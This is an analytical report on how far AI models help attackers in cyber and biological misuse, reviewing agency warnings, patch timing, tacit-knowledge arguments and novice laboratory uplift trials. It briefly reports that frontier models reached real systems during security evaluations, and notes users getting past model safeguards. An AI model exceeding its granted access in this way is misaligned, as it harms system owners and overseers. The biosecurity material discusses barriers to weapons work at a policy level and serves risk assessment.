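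British evidence from 2026 suggests that something like this has begun. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reported on 24 November that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. Attackers were using software meant for authorised security testing, together with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. They exploited known weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked, but did let them attack faster, more persistently and on a larger scale at lower cost.

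These attackers had enough expertise already, so an analyst watching for novices with expert skills would have missed them. Many organisations with old, well-known weaknesses had probably escaped because nobody had found the time to attack them. In Murray and colleagues' study of nine kinds of cyberattack, the simulated experts never rated the number of attempts per attacker as the largest source of added harm. The NCSC's account gives some reason to think they underrated it.

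Similar accidents happened during safety testing. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details, so a shortage of skilled attackers could not have protected those systems.

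### The time between a flaw's publication and its use

When a software maker publishes a flaw along with its patch, attackers learn that the flaw exists. They used to need a while to turn it into an exploit, and defenders also relied on that interval to test the patch and install it.

Suppose attackers need 30 days to produce a working exploit and a company installs patches within 14. In the terms used earlier, the requirement is 30 days, the attacker has 14 days before the opportunity closes, and the margin is about 2.1. If an exploit takes only 3 days, the margin falls to 0.2 and the company is exposed for 11 days. Unusually, the defender can restore the attacker's shortage of time. If the company installs patches within one day, the margin rises to 3.

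The NCSC wrote in January 2024 that the interval was already shrinking and that AI was highly likely to speed this up. Sixteen months later it put the interval at "days" and was almost certain that AI would shorten it further. The agency did not define the interval or give a series of measurements in either assessment. The definition matters because the interval may start when a researcher reports the flaw, when the maker publishes it, or when a patch comes out, and may end when someone demonstrates an exploit or when an investigator first sees one in a real attack.

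An average time to exploitation is biased whichever dates an analyst chooses. It can include only flaws that somebody is known to have exploited, so it leaves out the many that nobody ever uses. If it includes zero-days, attacks that came before the patch count as negative times and pull the average down. Investigators may discover an attack long after it happened, which makes attackers look slower than they were. Recent flaws make attackers look faster, because a flaw published last month can enter the figures only if someone exploited it within a month. The latest average will therefore look short even if attackers have not sped up. A falling average is weak evidence about AI unless the analyst has allowed for these effects.

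An average also doesn't show how soon the fastest attackers arrive, which is what a defender most needs to know. If exploits take 30 days to appear on average but a third appear within two, a company that patches in five days is still exposed to that third.

### The strain of patching faster

Defenders can respond by patching sooner, but they have far more to patch. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports, quoting NCSC head Richard Horne, that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised exposing fewer systems to the internet and patching within hours.

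An organisation that patches within hours has little time to check whether the patch breaks anything. A faulty patch can take systems offline without any attack.

The choice is harder for hospitals, factories and power companies, because a failed update may stop equipment that people depend on. The old interval gave them time to be careful. If they keep their old update schedules, they are exposed to attack for longer, but updating faster will cause more outages.

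### Whether defenders gain first

A tool that finds flaws is as useful to the people who fix software as to those who attack it. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, makes both points about the newest models. Defenders also have a structural advantage, because a software maker needs to find and fix a flaw only once to protect every customer who installs the patch.

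Developers have also tried to give defenders a head start. When Anthropic (2026) announced Mythos Preview, it set up Project Glasswing, which brought together the Linux Foundation and companies including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft to secure widely used software. Security teams can now apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD has a patch, and the record number of fixes during 2026 suggests that the head start helped.

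Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, nevertheless expects attackers to gain more for now because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely, according to the September article by Martin. A criminal whose AI agent crashes a stranger's server loses very little, but a company that lets an agent change its payroll system has to be confident that people will still be paid. Models that are better at hacking will reduce this difference only if they are also more trustworthy.

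The evidence from 2026 favours defenders at first and then becomes less clear. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates, and by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November experts still saw no rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws software makers were finding, though Horne expected an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. Three weeks later the NCSC reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

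The last two observations are compatible. Attackers can use AI more often without exploiting more of the newly found flaws, and the attackers the NCSC described were using old ones. Some may have switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway, which would not have raised the total number of attacks much. Investigators also learn of many intrusions late, so the low count for the autumn may be incomplete.

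A faster supply of fixes could make organisations that patch quickly safer than before. But attackers learn from every published fix about another weakness that slower organisations still have. The NCSC predicted this division in 2025 and saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for defence by 2027. The agency now thinks attackers are likely to use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Some of that technology is so old that its makers have stopped issuing patches, and its owners can protect it only by isolating or replacing it.

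## Laboratory skill: the argument from tacit knowledge

An AI agent can carry out a whole attack on a computer network and learn within minutes whether each step worked. Biological work is slower, and people still do most of it by hand. Some scholars of biological weapons argue that this protects the public, because making such a weapon requires tacit knowledge that written instructions do not provide.

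AI developers have relied on this argument too. In 2024 OpenAI judged that its o1-preview and o1-mini models could help experts with planning but posed limited risk. Its reason, as quoted in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, was that creating a biological threat "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

The strongest form of the argument consists of four claims. An attack takes practised skill at every stage. The people most likely to attempt one lack that skill. No document can replace it, because a document contains only what its writer could put into words. This will remain true as long as people have to learn laboratory work by doing it.

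### What the state programmes needed

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, concluded that developing biological weapons is difficult, slow and expensive, and rarely achieves the expected results however much a government spends. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and a colleague had interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the former American and Soviet programmes. The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* gives some of the learning times these interviewees reported. American scientists said they needed about two decades to feel they knew enough about their agents to use them as weapons. A Soviet institute founded in the 1970s and staffed by leading virologists took about five years, even with training from experienced weapons scientists.

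Even within the Soviet programme, written instructions were not always enough to transfer production from one site to another. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes a weapon that a Russian institute designed and a plant in Kazakhstan was supposed to produce. The plant received extensive protocols and samples but took five years to achieve production. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to local equipment and conditions took three more years of experiments.

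Experts may also underrate what they know. When Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make such a weapon, the scientist at first said it would be easy. When asked to go through every stage, the scientist kept adding things the terrorists would have to know, and finally decided it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists reacted the same way. However, all these scientists may have been listing what their own programmes had needed, and an attacker might manage with much less.

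The same doubt applies to the learning times. The American programme ended in 1969 and the Soviet one in the early 1990s, so the figures are for old methods. Both governments also wanted weapons that would work reliably in war, which is a demanding goal. The interviews are good evidence that expertise in biology is not enough to make someone able to build a weapon, but weaker evidence about the minimum skill that a less ambitious attack requires.

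Vogel makes a similar case about more recent science in *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal. Vogel disputes "deskilling", the idea that new tools let people skip skills they once had to learn. A virology experiment published in 2002 had worried officials because its materials were on sale and its method was in print. Vogel found that the experiment depended on a preparation that the researchers judged to be ready by sight and other senses. Others who lacked this know-how failed to repeat the experiment, even with the written protocol and free access to materials.

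In the podcast, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that a visiting researcher from Belgium spent about a year in the original laboratory learning the technique, succeeded, and then could not reproduce the work at home. The scientists suspected a difference in the water, so the failure may have had nothing to do with skill. The case shows that written methods leave out a lot, and that a trained scientist could learn the missing skill in about a year.

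Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that people have predicted deskilling from every major new tool since the 1980s. Those predictions failed, which is a reason to doubt the next one. But most earlier tools did one job and needed a specialist to run them, whereas a chatbot answers questions about many jobs in plain language. According to George Mason University's summary of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's views (2024), new technologies, including AI, themselves require new expertise. That is truer of specialised design software than of a chatbot.

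### Aum Shinrikyo and the cost of secrecy

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known group to have tried to make biological weapons without state support. It failed, although it carried out a deadly chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) examined the difficulties the cult met in its biological and chemical programmes. According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the research drew on extensive interviews with key members, some of them on death row.

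The cult's members included people with graduate degrees in biology and chemistry, so a lack of basic laboratory training is unlikely to explain the failure. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts more weight on organisation. Scientists learn by working side by side, comparing results and admitting mistakes. Secret programmes hinder this because their leaders divide the work and limit what each person knows. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that secret programmes, including Aum's, have stopped work, moved equipment or destroyed records in response to a coming inspection or police activity.

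This explanation is incomplete, because the cult had the same need for secrecy in its chemical work, yet got much further and carried out an attack. The difference may be due to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's other main point, that living material is unpredictable and experience with one agent helps little with another. But Aum is a single case with several problems at once, so nobody can say which of them it would have had to solve to succeed.

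Someone working alone has nobody to hide results from, so secrecy does less damage to the flow of information. But that person must learn every skill that a team would divide among its members. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley believes that no individual can hold all the knowledge that a weapons programme needs.

### Three kinds of know-how

*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) traces the idea of tacit knowledge in the natural sciences to Michael Polanyi, who argued that science depends on learned practices and unstated standards as well as explicit methods. Later writers have divided tacit knowledge into types, and in October 2026 scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, distinguished three. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that somebody could write down, or has written down somewhere obscure. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as muscle memory. Communal tacit knowledge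 belongs to a group whose members coordinate their expertise.

In the podcast, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives an example from physics that shows how the first two combine. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported measurements of sapphire that Western colleagues thought too good to be true. The method involved hanging the sapphire from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union broke up, a visiting scientist showed a British laboratory how to grease the thread with oil from human skin. That step can be written in one sentence, but the British group still needed about a year to match the results after watching it work.

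Weak tacit knowledge is the kind an AI adviser can most plausibly supply. The adviser can gather advice scattered across manuals and old discussions, and answer follow-up questions that a printed protocol cannot. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center says that language models can help users replace know-how that once took decades of experience. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill, including muscle and sense memory, comes from hands-on teaching, not reading. Both claims can be true because they concern different kinds of knowledge.

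An adviser cannot give anyone manual skill. It can suggest exercises and comment on a photograph of the result, which may shorten the practice, but the learner still has to practise. The learner must also notice that something looks wrong before asking about it, whereas a teacher in the same room would often notice first.

A model can answer questions in several specialisms, so it could replace some of the communal knowledge that a small team would get from its members. But it has no information about a particular laboratory's equipment, supplies and habits unless someone records it, and much of the trouble at the plant in Kazakhstan came from local conditions like these.

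Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also objects that beginners can't tell when a model's advice is wrong. This is a serious problem for beginners, but it depends on how often models are wrong, and models are improving. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that mistaken advice from mid-2025 models explained some failures that had looked like a lack of hand skill, and that 2026 models no longer made several of those mistakes. A safety argument that relies on models giving bad advice will therefore go out of date much sooner than one that relies on beginners lacking hand skill.

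### Days, months or years

SecureBio's main complaint is that people use one term for skills that differ greatly in difficulty. In Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, the group estimates how long each takes to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
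| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the need for expert judgement is a real barrier for novices. But they argue that a dangerous result does not require all of that judgement, and that the simplest misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They conclude that biosecurity professionals may rely too much on people's inexperience as a safeguard. Their argument is about how high the barrier was to begin with, so it would hold even if AI gave no help.

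The table is more useful than a single word for all these skills, but the times are professional estimates, based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, and not measurements. Everything then depends on which skills a harmful act cannot do without. Suppose a task has ten routine steps and a beginner passes each with probability 0.8. The chance of passing all ten is about 11%. If a few months of practice raises each probability to 0.95, the chance rises to 60%. Now add one step that takes expert judgement and that this person passes one time in a hundred. The overall chance falls to 0.6%, and more practice at the routine steps can hardly improve it. (These numbers are invented.)

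Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks there are many such steps, since an agent still has to be processed, produced at larger scale and tested before it is a weapon. Jia and colleagues think the easiest misuse may have none. They disagree partly because Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is describing a dependable weapon, while Jia and colleagues are describing any serious misuse. Outsiders cannot settle the matter from published work because, as the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* notes, governments and companies keep key evidence about offenders' technical bottlenecks confidential to prevent misuse. That is sensible, but the public therefore has to take either side's central premise largely on trust.

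### What graduates and student competitors can show

To support their case, Jia and colleagues note that American institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. Each year about 7,500 students, some still at school, enter iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems. Amateurs use community laboratories, and a few teenagers have done gene editing at home. They also say that training material is easy to find, that people can become competent within weeks, and that many procedures work despite a fair amount of error.

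These figures show that ordinary people can learn routine laboratory work, but they are much weaker evidence that people can learn it alone. A biology student has teachers, equipment that somebody else maintains, and classmates to ask. Competition teams have instructors and choose projects they hope will work. The counts also leave out everyone who tried and gave up, so they do not give a success rate. SecureBio itself estimates that even the simplest manual skills take weeks instead of days to learn without supervision.

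The home experimenters are a closer comparison because they work outside institutions. But they can describe a failed experiment online and ask strangers for help, which someone hiding a crime would find risky. An AI adviser may matter most here because it can answer questions without the user having to tell another person, although a company that runs the model may notice the questions.

Perhaps more importantly, the degree figures suggest that many people already have routine skills and would not need to learn them for an attack. At the 2022 rate, American institutions would award more than 1.3 million such degrees in a decade, though some people earn more than one and not every graduate is good at laboratory work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials needed for an attack, and Righetti's model starts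 with about 89,000. The numbers differ so much mainly because they count different things. If Jia and colleagues are right about which skills matter, the smaller figures underestimate how many people have the skills, though they could still be right about how many also have the materials.

### The sceptics of 2024 and later evidence

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Aidan Peppin and twelve colleagues, reviewed the published evidence in December 2024 and found that the evidence did not support popular fears about current models. Three of the four studies it covered compared people using a language model with people using only the internet. Two of these found no statistically significant improvement, and the third reported a minor one without enough detail to judge it. The participants planned attacks on paper, and a chatbot should help most with planning, so the results were a fair reason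 to doubt the fears about models of that time.

The review's second argument was that obtaining information is only an early step toward an attack, so better planning alone might not make an attack much more likely. Peppin and colleagues found no study that measured how better information affected the later steps. They still called it irresponsible to dismiss the risk, described biological harm from AI as a future danger rather than an immediate one, and asked for better tests of future models.

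Parts of their position have held up better than others. The planning studies used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so they are weak evidence about the models of 2026. A month after the review, the *International AI Safety Report* found growing evidence that general-purpose AI was lowering some barriers for both novices and experts, although its real-world effect remained unclear. Researchers have since run the hands-on trials that were missing. But nobody has publicly shown that AI can guide an untrained person through the whole chain. Vogel, in *AI and bio threat assessments*, written after July 2025, still calls the use of AI for such weapons a distant possibility.

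The most direct challenge to the role of tacit knowledge is Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (June 2025). They argue that safety assessments wrongly assume that weapons development requires tacit knowledge, because people can break a demanding task into parts and put the guidance for each part into words. Their main historical example is a Norwegian extremist who made explosives in 2011 without scientific training, learning from online sources and solving problems as they arose. They also report that three models available in 2024 could give accurate guidance on a difficult laboratory task.

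The Norwegian case refutes any claim that an untrained person working alone can never master complex technical work. It is weaker evidence about biology, because explosives do not vary as living material does. It was also chosen because it succeeded, and nobody knows how many people tried something similar and failed. The models' accurate guidance shows that know-how can be put into words, but not that a beginner could follow it.

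Automation offers a way to do laboratory work without learning the manual skills. In 2024, Peppin and colleagues mentioned that automated laboratories could be misused, but they knew of no public experiments on this. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into a molecular biology experiment and run the instruments. The person making the request needs much less skill than before. But people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and dealt with several equipment failures, and the demonstrations did not involve cells or animals. Turner notes that the study does not show that novices could do dangerous work there. The people who run the laboratory are now the ones with the skill, and they can refuse a request if they are paying attention. Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist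 whom Turner cites, questioned whether the Shanghai laboratory had enough human oversight.

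## Laboratory skill: what trials with AI have measured

By 2025, AI models could answer written questions about laboratory problems better than most specialists. This doesn't show whether an untrained person can turn those answers into working experiments. The best evidence on that comes from two laboratory trials, both using models from 2025 or earlier. The larger trial found much less benefit than most experts had expected.

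### Written tests

The Virology Capabilities Test of 2025 consists of practical troubleshooting questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading reasoning model outscored 94% of expert virologists on it, even in the experts' own specialties. Each question comes with several statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true one and no false ones. Experts averaged 22%, while random guessing on a list of five statements would succeed about 3% of the time.

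Zhang and colleagues tested how much of this ability novices gain by using the models. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them problems from eight collections, including the virology test. Some participants used several leading models of the time, while others had only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight collections. The headline figure, that they were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices averaged 5% without AI, little better than guessing, and 28% with it, above the experts' score. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30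 minutes per question, and only ten novices answered the multiple-choice questions, each answering many.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology, a model working alone scored 49%, while novices using AI scored 25%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people were not getting the best results the models could give. The novices also could not reliably tell when their answers were right. Those who said they were 100% certain were right about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without.

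AI gave no advantage on the eighth collection, a long virology design problem, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without. Both groups had received the published paper the problem was based on. Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed the need to search for information, where AI would otherwise have helped. That is plausible, but this comparison is less reliable than the others because part of the instructions was missing and the models sometimes refused to answer.

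Refusals probably did little to lower scores elsewhere, since 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory that also does biological research, announced that they would study how people use AI in laboratory work (Axios, *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab*, 2024). The results of a pilot came out in December 2025, by which time OpenAI had replaced the model in the study, o1, with newer ones.

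In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common, low-hazard, three-day procedure. Five had o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people in the AI group succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one in the internet-only group.

With groups this small, chance could easily produce that gap. If AI made no difference and four of the ten would have succeeded anyway, a random split would put at least three of them in the AI group about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, so the results do not show what anyone could do alone. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper gives three for the other group but also reports that only one more person in that group succeeded, which would make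 two.

Romero-Severson and colleagues present the work as a pilot and do not claim a statistically significant effect. They argue that such studies should focus more on how AI raises people's skills than on statistical significance. They observed that in early trials, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The problem seemed to go away after the switch to o1, although volunteers complained that its long answers slowed them down. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the findings more boldly on its website, as showing ways AI can raise novices' skills.

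### 153 novices and eight weeks

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far, run by Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

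Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to find a method and choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could not ask for help from staff or from strangers online. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

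Three of the five tasks were "core" steps in producing a virus, and the main measure was how many people completed all three. The virus was one that cannot replicate by itself. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the completion rates for each task:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
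| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but slightly worse on the main measure.

### Why nine successes settle so little

The percentages in the last row represent four people who finished with AI and five who finished without it. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8% and AI would have appeared to help. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

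Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes. They had assumed that 18.8% would finish without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference that a trial of this size would probably have detected. They calculated that, with so few people finishing, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which here would mean a rise from 6.6% to about 12%, or nearly twice as many successful novices. The trial can more confidently rule out the very large effect that they had planned for.

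After the trial ended, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and gives about an 85% probability that AI helps at least a little. Including the many successes on easier tasks makes the estimate more precise, but assumes that AI's benefit on those tasks is relevant to its benefit on harder ones. Multiplying the estimate across tasks would be misleading. Three tasks at 1.42 would give a 2.9-fold gain if the gains were independent, but the same model estimates a gain of only 1.32 for the whole core sequence.

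Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 steps, and found that for 21 of them, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the AI group. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. A few extra people who start a task can therefore put the AI group ahead at several steps in a row. Still, the result suggests that AI helped people start tasks and get further in them, even if they didn't finish.

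### What the novices found hard

AI seems to have helped most with growing cells. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner, and its success rate was 14 percentage points higher, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was 17 points and significant. One significant result among several tasks is not strong evidence, but similar numbers of people had dropped out of each group, so dropouts are unlikely to explain it.

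This was also the task the researchers had expected to be hard because of tacit knowledge. It requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet-only group completed it without a mentor or AI. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, which suggests that video can supply some of what a mentor demonstrates. The result supports Jia and colleagues' view that people can learn basic laboratory skills quickly, at least when somebody else provides the laboratory.

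The harder tasks gave different results, with the same able minority tending to succeed at both assembling DNA and producing the virus. People had to complete the cell task before they could try to produce the virus, so everyone who produced it had done two of the three core tasks. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, about 2.9% of the AI group and 2.2% of the internet group would have finished all three. The actual share was about twice that in the AI group and about three times that in the internet group. An average novice therefore had a lower chance of success than the headline rates, and an exceptional novice had a higher one.

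People who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check this. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph, although the models could comment on images. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less useful, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped them.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, since participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one product from start to finish. But they had only eight weeks and four hours of general training in using AI, and they could not study at home. Someone with more time and better tools might get more out of the same models.

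### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks. Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

| Group | With AI | Internet only |
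|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| 30 superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| 17 virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The median forecasts of the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the other two groups. In laboratory work, most forecasters expected a barrier to fall sooner than it did, whereas in hacking, models overcame a test that specialists had expected to stay difficult for some time.

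The virologists' forecasts were furthest off, mainly because they overestimated what novices could do without AI. They expected 30% to finish with only the internet, more than four times the actual share, and thought AI would raise their 30% figure by a third. Superforecasters started from a much lower rate and expected AI to double it. The virologists may have underrated how much they themselves knew, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's former weapons scientists did at first. However, the sample of 17 is small, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

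Forecasters' estimates of the danger changed only a little after they learned the result. Parry and colleagues had asked them for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 who answered again, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 lowering their estimate, 30 keeping it and nine raising it. When forecasters were asked to suppose that a later trial found 25% succeeding with AI and 5% without, their median estimate was 0.7%.

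They also predicted the results if Active Site repeated the trial. The median forecaster, who had first expected 27% of participants to succeed with AI, now expected 7% with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. The 2026 figure is about what the internet-only group achieved in 2025, so it implies almost no benefit from a year of progress in AI.

### Advice that failed before the bench

Those forecasts were made before anyone had published a detailed account of how the AI group failed. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues of SecureBio and RAND reconstructed the failure from laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on the DNA task, the only one where the AI group had done worse.

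Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right components from a set and a suitable way to combine them. This step needs no manual skill, so one would expect a language model to help most here. In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people with AI requested materials, and the trial team recorded 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people then completed the task, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

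But many of the 56 had requested several components, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked what each person had used in their last attempt. They found that 27 had used the wrong components and another four the wrong method, so 31 people had gone to the bench with a plan that could not succeed. Of the 29 whose plan could have worked, 12 completed the task and 17 did not. A further 17 people never requested materials.

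Most of the people who requested materials and then failed had therefore made a mistake that no amount of bench practice would have corrected. The models had often given them wrong advice. Hong and colleagues also reported that the models frequently suggested incorrect components, but the study's count of material requests did not show how much this mattered.

### Why 41% is an upper estimate

Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded, about twice the 21% rate that the original count implied. Rodriguez and colleagues are right to say only that success at the hands-on step could be "as high as" 41%.

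The 29 people with workable plans were not a random sample. They may have been more careful or better at questioning the models, and these qualities also help in the lab. With better advice, probably between 12 and about 25 of the 60 people would have succeeded. The number would be 12 (20%) if the other 31 would still have failed, and about 25 if they were as capable as the 29.

Counting only the last attempt may also push the figure up. Someone who started with a workable plan, failed because of poor technique and then switched to a worse plan would count as a planning failure. Nobody who succeeded could be misclassified this way. Since people could try as often as they liked, 41% is the share who eventually succeeded over several weeks, not the chance that a single attempt would work.

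Better advice on this task alone would have had a limited effect on the trial's main measure, completion of all three core tasks. About 14 people in the AI group produced the virus. If all of them had also assembled the DNA, completions would have risen from four to about 14, or 18% of the group. For a larger increase, the AI would also have had to help more people produce the virus, or save them enough time to do so.

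An 18% success rate would still be well above the 7% that forecasters expect from a repeat in 2026. The 18% figure is an upper limit, not a prediction, but it shows how much the trial's result could change even if no participant's manual skills improved.

### How long the 2025 result can be relied on

The trial remains good evidence about novices using the models of mid-2025. It is reassuring about later models only if whatever stopped those novices would also stop novices using later models. A lack of manual skill might still stop them, but wrong advice might not, because later models may give better advice.

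The 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues examined avoided several of the serious mistakes and handled badly written questions much better. Handling such questions well may matter as much as giving better answers, because novices phrase questions badly and often cannot tell which detail the model needs. Rodriguez and colleagues think future trials could find a larger benefit.

Their comparison shows only that 2026 models give better advice on problems taken from the trial, and written tests had already led forecasters to expect too much from the 2025 models. People might still ignore good advice, or follow it and fail at the bench. About 14 members of the internet-only group assembled the DNA without any AI, which is also a reason for caution about how much wrong advice explains.

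AI companies released four new frontier models during the trial, according to a post by one of its authors for the evaluation group METR (2026). Participants received two newer models before the trial ended, but one arrived only on day 35 of 39. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session, and the reanalysis nearly nine months after that. Anyone who cited the trial in late 2026 as evidence about current AI was relying on results from models more than a year old.

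### Trained biologists

Novices may be the wrong people to test if the most likely attackers already have some training. People who know the field can reject bad advice and ask better questions, so the same model may help them more. In OpenAI's 2024 written experiment, access to GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and students' by 0.25, although neither gain was statistically significant.

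Anthropic has since reported larger effects. In its 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4.5, PhD-level biologists scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology exercise with the model as with the internet alone. In a 2026 study for Claude Mythos Preview, which had 33 participants, biologists with AI earned an average of 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. The graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

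A developer ran these tests on its own products, and they measure planning, the part of the work where novices had also gained most. Some earlier uplift studies were much smaller, with eight to ten participants, according to Zhang and colleagues. Anthropic's trials of Claude 4 with novices contributed to its decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

Nobody appears to have published a bench trial that compares trained biologists working with and without AI. In December 2025 OpenAI reported an experiment in which a model suggested improvements to an existing laboratory procedure and scientists tested them. The experiment measured how good the suggestions were, not how much more the scientists could do with AI than without it.

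Such a trial would be harder to run than the one with novices. METR points out that experts are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when the work is new. Experiments with possible harmful uses also need closer supervision. The lack of data matters because, in Sandberg and Nelson's model, capable actors are the most likely to succeed when an attack takes many steps. A small gain for them could add more risk than a large gain for people who would still fail at a later stage.

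### Tests of 2026 models

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a bench trial of any group using 2026 models. Active Site says it intends to repeat its study. The first study cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR expects later ones to be quicker, but considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money.

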